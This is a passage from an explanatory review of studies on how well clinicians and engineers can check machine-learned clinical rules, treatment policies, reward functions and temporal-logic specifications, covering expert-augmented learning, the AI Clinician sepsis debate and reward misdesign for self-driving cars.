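A reviewer approving a rule usually has more time than the doctors in these experiments and can ask for data and consult colleagues, but has no patient at hand. In the simulated ward, the monitor showed high blood pressure next to advice that would raise it further, but a reviewer reading "if the patient has sepsis and produces little urine, increase the vasopressor" has to imagine the patient with leaky heart valves.

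A missed flaw also recurs each time the rule is applied. Suppose a dangerous rule applies to 500 patients a year and doctors stop its advice 83% of the time, as in the simulation. The other 85 patients would still receive the wrong treatment. Each override protects only one patient, unless the hospital collects the overrides and somebody notices that they all concern the same rule.

A hospital that multiplies its reviewers' miss rate by its users' miss rate will probably overestimate its protection. If reviewers miss 40% of flaws and users miss 17%, the result is about 7%, but that assumes their errors are unrelated. A flaw that looks plausible to a reviewer will often look plausible to a colleague at the bedside, and the lung pathology trial shows how much errors can overlap. Approval may also make users less watchful. The doctors in the simulation knew that the system was untested on patients,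 whereas a senior physician's signature on a rule implies that it has been vetted.

Some flawed rules give users no visible recommendation to reject. Most of these experiments showed users a wrong recommendation, so they tested for errors of commission. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk could have caused errors of omission. If a hospital had used it to list patients to admit, the asthma patients would have been missing from the list. A doctor would have had to notice their absence without any prompt, while attending to the patients the model had marked as urgent.

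## Whether experts do better when they predict before they see the rule

Reviewers who already know what an algorithm found tend to invent reasons for it, and clinicians who have read a model's advice tend to shift their judgments towards it. Blind elicitation is meant to avoid both problems by asking experts what they expect before showing them what the model learned. Expert-augmented machine learning is a procedure for reviewing a whole list of decision rules this way.

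### Two rankings of the same rules

The procedure starts with rules learned by RuleFit, each of which selects a subgroup of patients. For each rule, a clinician sees the typical value and range of every variable in the rule, both for the subgroup and for all patients. In the intensive care study by Gennatas and colleagues, the clinician judged how belonging to the subgroup changes the risk of death, choosing one of five answers from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". The screen didn't show how many of these patients had died.

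The researchers average the answers and rank the rules from lowest to highest expected risk. They also rank the rules by the actual death rate in each subgroup, then subtract one rank from the other:

gap = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians' estimate

A gap of −48 means the clinicians placed the subgroup 48 places higher than its rank by death rate. Because the comparison uses ranks, clinicians don't have to estimate percentages, but an error that raises all their estimates equally will not show up.

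The developer can investigate the rules with the largest gaps or reduce their influence automatically. The simplest way to do the latter is to delete every rule whose gap exceeds some limit. A gentler way is to recalculate the rules' weights so as to minimise

prediction error + λ × (g₁|a₁| + g₂|a₂| + … + gₖ|aₖ|)

where each a is a rule's weight and each g is the size of its gap divided by the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers. A larger g pushes the weight closer to zero. A gap of 20 gives a g of 50 if the clinicians nearly agree with one another (a standard deviation of 0.4) but only 20 if they are divided (1.0). The developer uses λ to set how far to trust the clinicians over the data.

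### What twelve disputed rules revealed

Gennatas and colleagues paid 15 clinicians in San Francisco $100 each to rate all 126 rules, which the algorithm had learned from the records of a Boston hospital. They took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. Their ratings were still informative. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by the clinicians' estimates, the actual death rate rose from each group to the next.

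The researchers then looked for explanations of the six largest gaps in each direction.

| Clinicians' estimate of risk | Number of rules | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the records for patients with low coma scores | 4 | The database gave patients with a breathing tube the lowest score |
| Higher than the records for older patients in otherwise good condition | 2 | Clinicians overestimated the danger of age |
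| Lower than the records for patients with high blood urea or bilirubin | 4 | Clinicians underestimated these signs |
| Lower than the records for patients with a high blood-oxygen ratio | 2 | Missing values and breathing tubes distorted the pattern |

The paper explicitly attributes only one of the four coma-score rules to the breathing tubes, but all four select patients with low scores. A very low score normally means that a patient is gravely ill, so the clinicians expected many deaths. But among patients with very low scores, those with tubes died less often and far outnumbered those without (6,493 to 1,236), which made a low score look less dangerous than it is.

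The clinicians could not have discovered this themselves. The researchers had to use a later release of the database to work out which patients had a tube, and ask its maintainers about the coding. According to Gennatas and colleagues, other researchers had largely ignored the problem, although the database had more than ten thousand citations.

The oxygen rules had a more complicated flaw. The blood-oxygen ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the dataset used the average, 332.6, for all of them. The two disputed rules concerned patients with ratios above about 337 and 342, so they excluded everyone with a filled-in value. About 60% of the patients who did have a measurement had a breathing tube. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The death rate for the mixture is roughly

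0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 4.6% = 9.6%

which is close to the 10% in the records for one of the rules. The clinicians expected a lower risk because a high ratio means that the lungs are working well, and they were right about patients without a tube. The algorithm was using the ratio largely as a sign of who had a tube.

The clinicians' ratings drew attention to these two rules, but Gennatas and colleagues credit part of the explanation to Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who had already noticed the problem with filled-in averages while working on additive models.

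In the other six cases, the researchers concluded that the clinicians were wrong. The two rules about age selected patients aged around 81 with good coma scores, oxygen values and kidney function, who were at less risk than the clinicians thought. Medical research had linked high urea and bilirubin to death, but the clinicians gave them too little weight. So half of the twelve most disputed rules were apparently sound, and a hospital that automatically deleted all twelve would have lost useful information about age and urea.

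### When deleting disputed rules helps

Gennatas and colleagues tested how accuracy changed as they deleted the most disputed rules, then progressively less disputed ones. Accuracy fell on held-back patients from the original records but rose on two other datasets. One contained the same patients after the maintainers had rebuilt the database, which changed some of the recorded values, and the other contained new patients from the following four years. But when the researchers kept only the 53 rules on which clinicians' judgments most closely matched the data, accuracy fell on these datasets too, so some disputed rules were evidently worth keeping.

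The clinicians' input also meant the model needed less data. With the most disputed rules removed, it reached its best accuracy on the rebuilt data after training on about 400 patients, compared with 800 when it used the full list. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the models on the rebuilt data, so the benefit seems to come from removing rules that depended on quirks of the old database.

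If developers choose λ by testing on held-back patients from the same records, the best value will be zero, which means ignoring the clinicians. They can see the benefit of the clinicians' input only with data from another period or hospital, which they may not have. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) similarly reports that pruning diagnostic scoring rules with domain knowledge greatly reduced their number but slightly lowered accuracy.

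### Children on ventilators

Digitale and colleagues applied the method to deciding when a child in intensive care can come off a ventilator. They asked 25 clinicians, including doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, to rate 46 rules. The median clinician took about 20 minutes. The clinicians' average ratings explained 66% of the variation in the rules' actual success rates.

The researchers then built seven versions of the model that used the ratings in different ways. The table compares some of them with the original.

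| Version | AUC in the original unit | AUC in a second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| All rules kept, disputed ones penalised | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| Most disputed rule deleted | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| Three most disputed rules deleted | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Eleven most disputed rules deleted | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The best version gained 0.007 in the second unit, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.013. This means it ranked about seven more pairs of observations correctly in every 1,000. Digitale and colleagues consider this gain unlikely to matter clinically. They suggest that the two units, which belong to the same medical centre, were too similar to show a larger benefit.

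All seven versions did better than the original in the second unit, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking one that happened to do well. But the researchers also recalculated the weights of the remaining rules with a different kind of regression. The main results don't include a model recalculated the same way without using the clinicians' ratings, so the new regression may account for some of the improvement.

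More than three-quarters of the best version's gain came from deleting one rule, the one described earlier whose group had no successes in the training data. It selected children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average and had not been recorded as ineligible for a breathing test. The model ranked this group last of 46, but the clinicians ranked it 43rd from the bottom, among the most promising.

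Digitale and colleagues think the clinicians may have misunderstood the question. A child whom doctors judge ready after only 12 hours probably has healthy lungs and good prospects. But the rule described children who were still on the ventilator at that point, whether or not they were ready, and most children needed several more days.

The later data nevertheless support the clinicians' answer. The group's success rates in the two test sets, 20% and 40%, were high for this dataset. It contains 1,089 successful removals and 56,378 four-hour observation periods, so the average rate is about 2% if each success belongs to one period. The clinicians may have given the right answer for the wrong reason. A program could have flagged this rule without their help, since a success rate of exactly zero often means that a group is small.

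The clinicians may have been wrong about some other disputed rules. They expected poor results for two groups of children who had been on ventilators for weeks, but the model ranked both groups considerably higher. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the clinicians gave too much weight to time on the ventilator, since most children eventually come off it. The review revealed no major data problem comparable to the miscoded coma scores.

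### Whether the order of questions matters

Neither study included a comparison group of clinicians who saw the outcomes before giving their opinion, so the results show that clinicians' expectations contain useful information but don't show that asking for them first improves a review. In the apartment-price experiments, people who estimated first corrected the model's errors about equally well whether or not they saw its formula, though a change in the screen may explain this.

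*Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) tested the order more directly with people recruited online. Participants looked at scatterplots of two variables, such as programmers' income and their free time, and described what they thought the true relationship was. Some plots reflected the true relationship, and others were misleading samples. Before seeing the data, one group adjusted a line on an empty chart to show the trend they expected and used a slider to show how certain they were. These participants drew 21% more correct conclusions and made 12% fewer false discoveries than people who gave their opinion only after seeing the data.

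A second experiment added displays that highlighted uncertainty in the sample or conflicts with the participant's expectation. Neither made a significant difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from stating an expectation. But the researchers chose questions about common knowledge and based the true answers on the beliefs of 40 other online workers, so participants' expectations were likely to be right. If most participants had shared a misconception, stating it first might have led them to reject accurate data. Koonchanok and colleagues mention this kind of anchoring as a possible side effect.

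### Experts who saw the rules before judging them

A more recent system uses the method's name but omits the blind ratings. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-warning system for intensive care that monitors heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen second by second and predicts dangerous changes within the next three hours. The researchers extracted 3,198 rules from a model trained on patients in Guangzhou, China, then used sparse regression to reduce them to 389.

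Three experts then read the rules and scored each from 1 (poor alignment with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong consistency with clinical practice). Like the neurologists who rated the dementia rules, they judged plausibility and were not asked to predict an outcome that the researchers could compare with the data. A rule that looked sensible because of a confounder could therefore have scored well.

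It is also unclear how the experts' scores reduced the list from 389 rules to 180. According to the paper, the researchers excluded a rule only if its average score was 1, meaning all three experts gave it the lowest score, and its accuracy was in the lowest third. Even if every rule in that third had averaged 1, this would have removed only about 130 rules and left about 259. The paper also mentions excluding rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell, but doesn't report how many.

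Fifteen experts then examined the 180 rules together with the patients who had triggered them, and voted on changes to their conditions. Finally, a program searched for the best numerical thresholds for the revised rules. Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of events that the system predicts (sensitivity) with the share of its alerts that are correct (precision):

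F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

This score was 0.52 with the 389 rules and 0.56 with the final system. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the experts, because the main results don't include a separate score for the system before the program adjusted the thresholds. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds of all 389 rules in the same way without expert input, or do this for 180 rules chosen by accuracy alone.

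The final system also did better than the original model on American patients, with an F1 score of 0.53 against 0.48 for the original's best-tuned version, but the same problem affects this comparison. The outcome also depended partly on clinical opinion, since experts reviewed each episode and decided whether it called for treatment. Rules that clinicians have revised may match the outcome labels better partly because they reflect the same opinions.

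The revised rules also missed more events and gave less warning. The final system predicted 1,045 of the 2,529 events among American patients, typically 20 minutes ahead. The best-tuned original model predicted 1,109, typically 40 minutes ahead, though with more false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts' rules were conservative, which may help clinicians accept the system. But losing 20 minutes of warning could matter for a patient whose blood pressure is about to collapse.

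Even if it is useful for experts to predict outcomes for given subgroups, they may not write good rules without an algorithm. Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, tried expert-written rules with symptom diaries from 214 patients. One expert listed seven warning signs, such as fever together with fatigue, joint pain and cough, and the researchers added severity thresholds for each symptom. The resulting rules predicted none of the 54 unplanned consultations and hospital admissions.

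An algorithm did slightly better. On held-back patients, its rules flagged 6 of 32 critical diary entries but also raised 122 false alarms, so only about 5% of the alarms were correct. Two oncologists, who were also co-authors, then reviewed seven rules that the algorithm had learned from the full dataset. They could see how each rule performed on the data used to learn it. They considered six of the seven reasonable and useful, though they suggested further conditions or tests for several. Trojan and colleagues conclude that algorithms can help experts think of rules. But the oncologists approved six rules learned by a method that raised many false alarms, which is also a reason to be cautious about asking experts for opinions after showing them the results.

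### Constraints that clinicians set in advance

Experts can also state their expectations before any rule exists, and a developer can build these into the model as monotonicity constraints. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this at Stanford in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, with records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Their model predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment.

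Five clinicians answered a survey about how an increase in each variable would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers identified the variables on which most of the five agreed and discussed them with a clinician on the project. They chose nine for which an increase should only lower predicted survival, including age, tumour stage, other illnesses and the level of PSA, a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer.

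An unconstrained model trained on 68,345 patients broke these expectations. In places, its predicted survival rose as the tumour stage or PSA level increased, even in ranges with many patients. The constrained model removed these reversals, and both models had an AUC of 0.77. The researchers also trained hundreds of pairs of models on smaller samples. The constraints improved accuracy in samples of 100 or 200 patients and made no visible difference in larger ones.

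Two models can be equally accurate and follow different logic because variables in medical records often rise and fall together. Suppose that stage (s) and PSA (p) are measured on scales where most patients have the same value for both, and compare two invented risk scores:

Model A: s + p
Model B: 3s − p

When s equals p, both models give 2s, so they make identical predictions for most patients. But Model B's predicted risk falls as PSA rises. For a patient with a stage of 1 and a PSA of 3, Model A gives 4 and Model B gives 0. If such patients are rare, an accuracy test will barely distinguish the models, although one of them could badly mislead the doctor of an unusual patient. A constraint on PSA rules out Model B without reducing accuracy, because Model A is still available.

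More data only partly solved this problem in the prostate study, where the differences between constrained and unconstrained models shrank as the training samples grew, then levelled off. When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, accuracy fell significantly at every sample size. The clinicians' expectations therefore agreed with the data overall, and the equal accuracy of constrained and unconstrained models doesn't mean that any constraint would have been harmless. But the researchers tested the models only on patients from the same database, so they haven't shown that the constraints help when conditions change.

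They also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model afterwards. Six clinicians each compared predictions for 36 patients. For each patient, they saw one bar chart per model, showing the five most influential variables and whether each raised or lowered predicted survival. The clinicians had watched a ten-minute video and taken a short quiz on how to read the charts, but didn't know how the models differed.

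The clinicians preferred the constrained model in 47.7% of cases (confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose.

Vallon and colleagues emphasise a more encouraging result, that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' explanations for a patient differed more (p = 0.031). Each unit of difference multiplied the odds by about 1.34. But clinicians chose the constrained model only about half the time overall, so if they favoured it when the differences were large, they must have favoured the unconstrained model when the differences were small. Reviewers who notice only large differences would miss many reversals.

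A survey of five clinicians produced nine usable constraints, while six clinicians who saw the finished models couldn't reliably tell which one satisfied them. This supports asking experts what they expect before showing them a model, although the two tasks weren't equally difficult. A chart for one patient may not show that a variable's effect has the wrong direction elsewhere in its range, and a full risk function would have made this easier to see. The models were also trained on only 400 patients each.

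### Errors that expectations can't expose

A gap appears only if the experts' expectations differ from the data. If clinicians share a misconception that has also shaped the records, the flawed rule will look well supported. The ventilator study is vulnerable to this because, as Digitale and colleagues acknowledge, its model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to remove the tube. If clinicians habitually leave some children on ventilators longer than necessary, the records will show few early removals in that group, the clinicians will expect few, and the two rankings will match.

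The formula for penalising disputed rules can make a shared misconception more harmful. It divides by the spread of answers, so a rule receives the heaviest penalty when the clinicians all make the same mistake. Asking more clinicians with similar training would not solve this, and their closer agreement might look like stronger evidence.

Experts can also give only limited answers if the dataset lacks the information they normally use. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes earlier studies that compared a radiologist's rules with rules mined from data. One mined rule predicted cancer from the density and volume of calcium deposits. The radiologist considered this rule risky without further evidence and had a similar one that also required an irregular shape. But the radiologist's own rules, which used 11 recorded features, matched the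 radiologist's diagnoses in only 18 of 30 cases. The other 12 diagnoses depended on features outside those 11.

The wording of the question matters as well. Asking the pneumonia doctors about asthma in advance would have exposed the asthma rule only if they ignored the effect of treatment. A doctor who allowed for it might have correctly predicted a low death rate. The prediction would have matched the records, so nobody would have investigated the rule. To avoid this, researchers could ask clinicians for two estimates, one for patients who receive the usual care and one for patients who don't. A large difference between them would show that the rule is unsafe for deciding who needs that care, even if the first estimate matches the data.

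## Whether people can check machine-written policies and specifications

Clinicians who review predictive rules can compare their expectations with what happened to patients. A treatment policy is harder to check, because the records don't show how patients would have done on treatments they never received. Reward functions and specifications, which define what a machine should aim for and avoid, are difficult to check because each allows a huge range of behaviour. A reviewer has to work out whether any of it is unacceptable.

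### A sepsis policy learned from hospital records

The AI Clinician is a learned treatment policy for sepsis. Doctors saw its dosing advice in one of the intensive care experiments described earlier. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to Nagendran and colleagues, its developers divided the hospital stays of 17,083 patients into four-hour blocks, and a program grouped blocks with similar patient measurements into 750 "states". The developers also divided doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, giving 25 possible treatments.

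For every state and treatment, they used the records to estimate how likely a patient was to be in each of the 750 states four hours later. A stay was worth +100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. In simplified form, the value of treatment a in state s is

value(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × value(s′)

where s′ stands for each possible next state and P for its probability. A treatment that eventually leads to survival in 80% of cases is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 points. The algorithm starts with any policy, calculates these values, switches each state to its most valuable treatment, and repeats this until nothing changes.

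The result is a table with 750 rows and one recommended treatment in each. A doctor could read it in an afternoon, but someone who thinks in terms of diagnoses and trends would learn little from an entry like "in state 517, give treatment 8". At about 14 blocks per patient, the records also contain on average only 13 examples of each combination of state and treatment, and fewer of unusual treatments. The developers therefore restricted the policy to treatments that doctors had given fairly often.

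### What critics found in the policy

Nobody could give the recommended doses to patients in old records, so the developers estimated the policy's results by importance sampling. This method gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends:

estimated value = Σ (weight × outcome) / Σ weight

A patient's weight is zero if the policy would never have chosen one of the treatments the patient received.

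Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original paper a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the real doctors. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 mildly ill patients receive no drugs and 5% die, while 40 severely ill patients receive drugs and 40% die. Overall, 19% die, so the doctors score 62. The "no drugs" policy is scored only on the 60 untreated patients, so it gets 90.

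In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agree that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but deny that the AI policy benefits in the same way, because on average it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Jeter and colleagues argue that a policy can still go untested on the sickest patients if it recommends something their doctors didn't do. Both sides accept that the records provide little evidence about recommendations that differ from what the doctors did, which are the ones a reviewer would most want to check.

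The critics also compared recommended doses with a patient's blood pressure. They built their own version of the policy because the developers had not yet released the code. It recommended no treatment during a 15-hour period in which one patient's pressure was below the usual target of 65 for much of the time. Jeter and colleagues blame this partly on the reward, which counted survival but not blood pressure.

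They also point out that four-hour blocks can conceal the order of events. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one block, the summary may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor. The algorithm could then learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. A doctor reading the finished table would see an odd recommendation, but not that the block length had caused it.

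The developers, Komorowski and colleagues, object that the critics had tested a different model on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and had shown a single chosen case. The case was unusual because the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little extra vasopressor. The developers also defend the reward, noting that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets and that treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival.

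So the critics found a recommendation that most doctors would question, but it may not have come from the original policy, and medical research couldn't establish that it was wrong. The developers had called the policy clinically interpretable because it relied mainly on sensible variables. Jeter and colleagues reply that a list of variables that matter overall doesn't explain any particular dose. The developers accept this, and stress that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready for use on patients.

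The developers reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. A reviewer could focus on the other 237, where doctors had rarely chosen it and the evidence for it is therefore weakest.

### Turning doctors' worries into tests

Three of the AI Clinician's developers later helped test it against hazards that doctors could name without reading the policy. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used expert opinion and medical literature to define four unsafe combinations of a patient's condition and treatment. A program then counted how often doctors' treatments and the policy's recommendations matched these combinations.

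| Patient's condition | Treatment counted as unsafe | How often doctors gave it in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the veins near the heart | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

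The policy chose unsafe treatments less often than doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe choice. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices, the original policy 20,079 and the retrained policy 18,929.

This gives a reviewer something definite to approve or reject, which the table of 750 states does not. It also shows that the penalty removed only about 6% of the original policy's unsafe choices. One possible reason is that the policy gives every patient in a state the same recommendation, even though their blood pressures can differ.

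However, the tests can detect only the four hazards they cover, and they depend on sound definitions of "unsafe". If doctors leave very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, some of them probably have a reason that isn't in the database. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other respects. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed cut-off for low pressure, and that pressure in the veins is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs.

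The retrained policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still ran from −100 to +100, a score of 99.5 would mean almost every patient survived. That is hard to believe, since about 22% of the patients in the original study died, and it strengthens the critics' doubts about estimating a policy's results from old records. The counts of unsafe choices don't depend on that estimate.

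### Reward functions that prefer a crash

A reviewer could examine the reward the algorithm tried to maximise instead of reading the policy. The reward is usually a short formula, and mistakes in it affect everything the machine learns. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on self-driving cars, most from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail.

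The researchers compared the total reward for two trips, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives normally and crashes halfway to its destination. Everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which the calculation was possible gave the crash a higher score.

They then asked how many crashes each reward function would tolerate before it favoured staying parked. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and loses C points in a collision. Driving and staying parked are then equally good when

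kilometres per collision = C

because the car earns C points between crashes and loses C points in each one. A penalty of 50 may look severe. On a 10-kilometre trip, a crash halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45, so this reward function correctly prefers the parked car. But it would also approve of a car that crashes a little more often than once every 60 kilometres.

Even under the strictest of the nine published reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable, according to a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Researchers may also keep penalties low because a car penalized too heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a low penalty and raise it during training,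 as long as they state the true reward separately.

Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A reviewer could easily approve of each of these rewards, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

These flaws passed the usual scrutiny of published research, but this is weak evidence about how experts perform when asked to approve a rule, since nobody had asked the journal reviewers to certify a car as safe. Most reviewers also lacked the necessary information, because only one of the ten publications studied in detail fully described its reward function and related settings. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the researchers. Once they had the numbers, they compared two simple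 trips and found a serious error that someone reading the formula term by term could miss.

### Sensible numbers that add up to the wrong goal

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues had 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design rewards for a very simple task. A simulated animal moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a numerical reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They could train the animal, watch the results and revise their numbers.

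After an hour, 53% submitted rewards that failed to express the task in every layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant chose the following:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The numbers rank the four conditions sensibly, with "neither hungry nor thirsty" best and "both" worst. But the animal maximises its total over 200 steps, and its best strategy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. It can collect 0.3 points again and again by staying at the water. If the food is nine steps away, the animal has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty, and after that it loses a point at every step on the way back.

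Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose reward values by judging how good each condition was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. A reviewer who asked only whether each value was reasonable would make the same mistake. Although participants could train the animal and watch what it did, 53% submitted a faulty reward. That figure isn't a miss rate, because they were designing rewards and not reviewing someone else's.

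Testing with one learning algorithm can also give false reassurance, because a reward that produces good behaviour in a demonstration may produce worse behaviour after a developer changes the algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several versions and whose final reward worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a version that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm.

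### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Engineers can also state requirements in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Algorithms can learn such specifications from examples, and researchers often describe the results as interpretable. In *STL*, a paper on signal temporal logic, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None had tested its claim on people other than its authors.

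Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home without getting too close to a red player. The specification was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win.

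An invented example shows what makes this hard. In the notation of temporal logic, F means "at some time" and the numbers give the permitted steps:

F[0,30](at the flag) and F[0,30](at home)

This formula seems to require that blue fetch the flag and return within 30 steps. But blue starts at home, so the second condition, being at home, is true before it moves. A plan in which blue walks to the flag and stays there satisfies the specification but loses. The correct version nests the second condition inside the first, so that blue must be at home at some time after it reaches the flag. An English translation has the same problem, because "blue is at the flag at some time and at home at some time" also sounds right.

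Each participant judged whether each of 30 specifications was valid, invalid because no plan could obey it, or invalid because blue could obey it and lose. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but half the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would score about 50%.

The result slightly understates how useful the participants would be as reviewers, because anyone who rejected an invalid specification for the wrong reason scored nothing, even though the rejection would have kept it out of use. But most of the errors that matter for safety were approvals of invalid specifications. Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. To approve a specification correctly,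 they needed to rule out every losing plan.

The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore not the main difficulty, so a hospital or manufacturer can't assume that translating a specification into plain language will make it safe to approve. Longer and more complex specifications weren't significantly harder, though the longest had only 49 symbols.

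Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely. They were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Less experienced participants were slightly more confident when they were right. An expert's confidence would therefore not help a manager decide which specifications need a second look.

Most participants were members of the public, the game was artificial, and mistakes could not hurt anyone. An engineer who knows a machine well may think of failures that these participants missed. But the experts' results suggest that knowing the notation isn't enough, and the specifications were simpler than those for almost any real robot.

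### A light that never comes on

Another study tested people who had all learned temporal logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began the research after a robotics specialist made a mistake while introducing the subject at a colloquium, and neither the speaker nor the audience seemed to notice. They gave short formulas about coloured lights to university students and to 29 researchers with experience of temporal logic. In one of these formulas, G means "always" and X means "in the next state":

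G(Red ⇒ (X(not Red) and X(X(Red))))

Several people translated this formula as "the red light blinks forever". The formula requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after. It is also satisfied if the light never comes on.

| Sequence of states | Does it satisfy the formula? | Does the light blink throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| on, off, on, off, … | Yes | Yes |
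| off, off, off, on, off, on, … | Yes | No, it starts late |
| off, off, off, off, … | Yes | No, it never comes on |
| on, on, off, off, … | No | No |

The third sequence satisfies the formula because a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A medical device could satisfy the requirement "whenever the alarm sounds, a nurse's pager rings within ten seconds" by never sounding the alarm.

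"Until" caused more errors. In this logic, "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but many people read it as allowing the red light to stay on forever. About half of the 57 students in one survey made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 in another. Others forgot that a formula without "always" applies only to the first state. A lift with the specification "if the door is open, the motor is off" would have to obey it only at the moment it starts up.

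When participants translated formulas into English, 15% of the researchers' answers and 23 to 24% of the students' were wrong. Translating from English into logic was harder, with error rates of 28% for the researchers and 47% for the students. Letting an AI write the formula therefore leaves people with the easier task, but they still make errors on it. These rates may be higher than usual, because Greenman and colleagues had picked questions that produced many errors in an earlier round. But they may be lower than the rates for longer formulas, because these were only a line long.

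Professionals make similar mistakes on real projects. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), a team that included engineers from Mitsubishi Electric, translated 24 dangerous motorway situations from an international standard into temporal logic. Early versions left out the condition that the situation must begin safely, so most of the formulas for dangerous manoeuvres were automatically true of some recordings, such as those in which two cars started too close together. The team discovered the omission during trials and used a program to help compare formulas with their intended meaning.

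### Why examples didn't help

If people approve specifications because they don't think through the consequences, making them work out examples might help. A follow-up paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. A blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants judged whether each of ten specifications was valid.

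One group only had to answer. The other two had to draw paths that obeyed the specification before answering. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" and one losing path to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program also rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
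| Paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All the groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them weren't statistically significant. With only about 14 people left in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large improvement. The averages also leave out eight participants who gave up, so a less willing group of reviewers might do worse. Scores were higher than in the first experiment, but that doesn't show that people had improved, since this one offered two answers instead of three.

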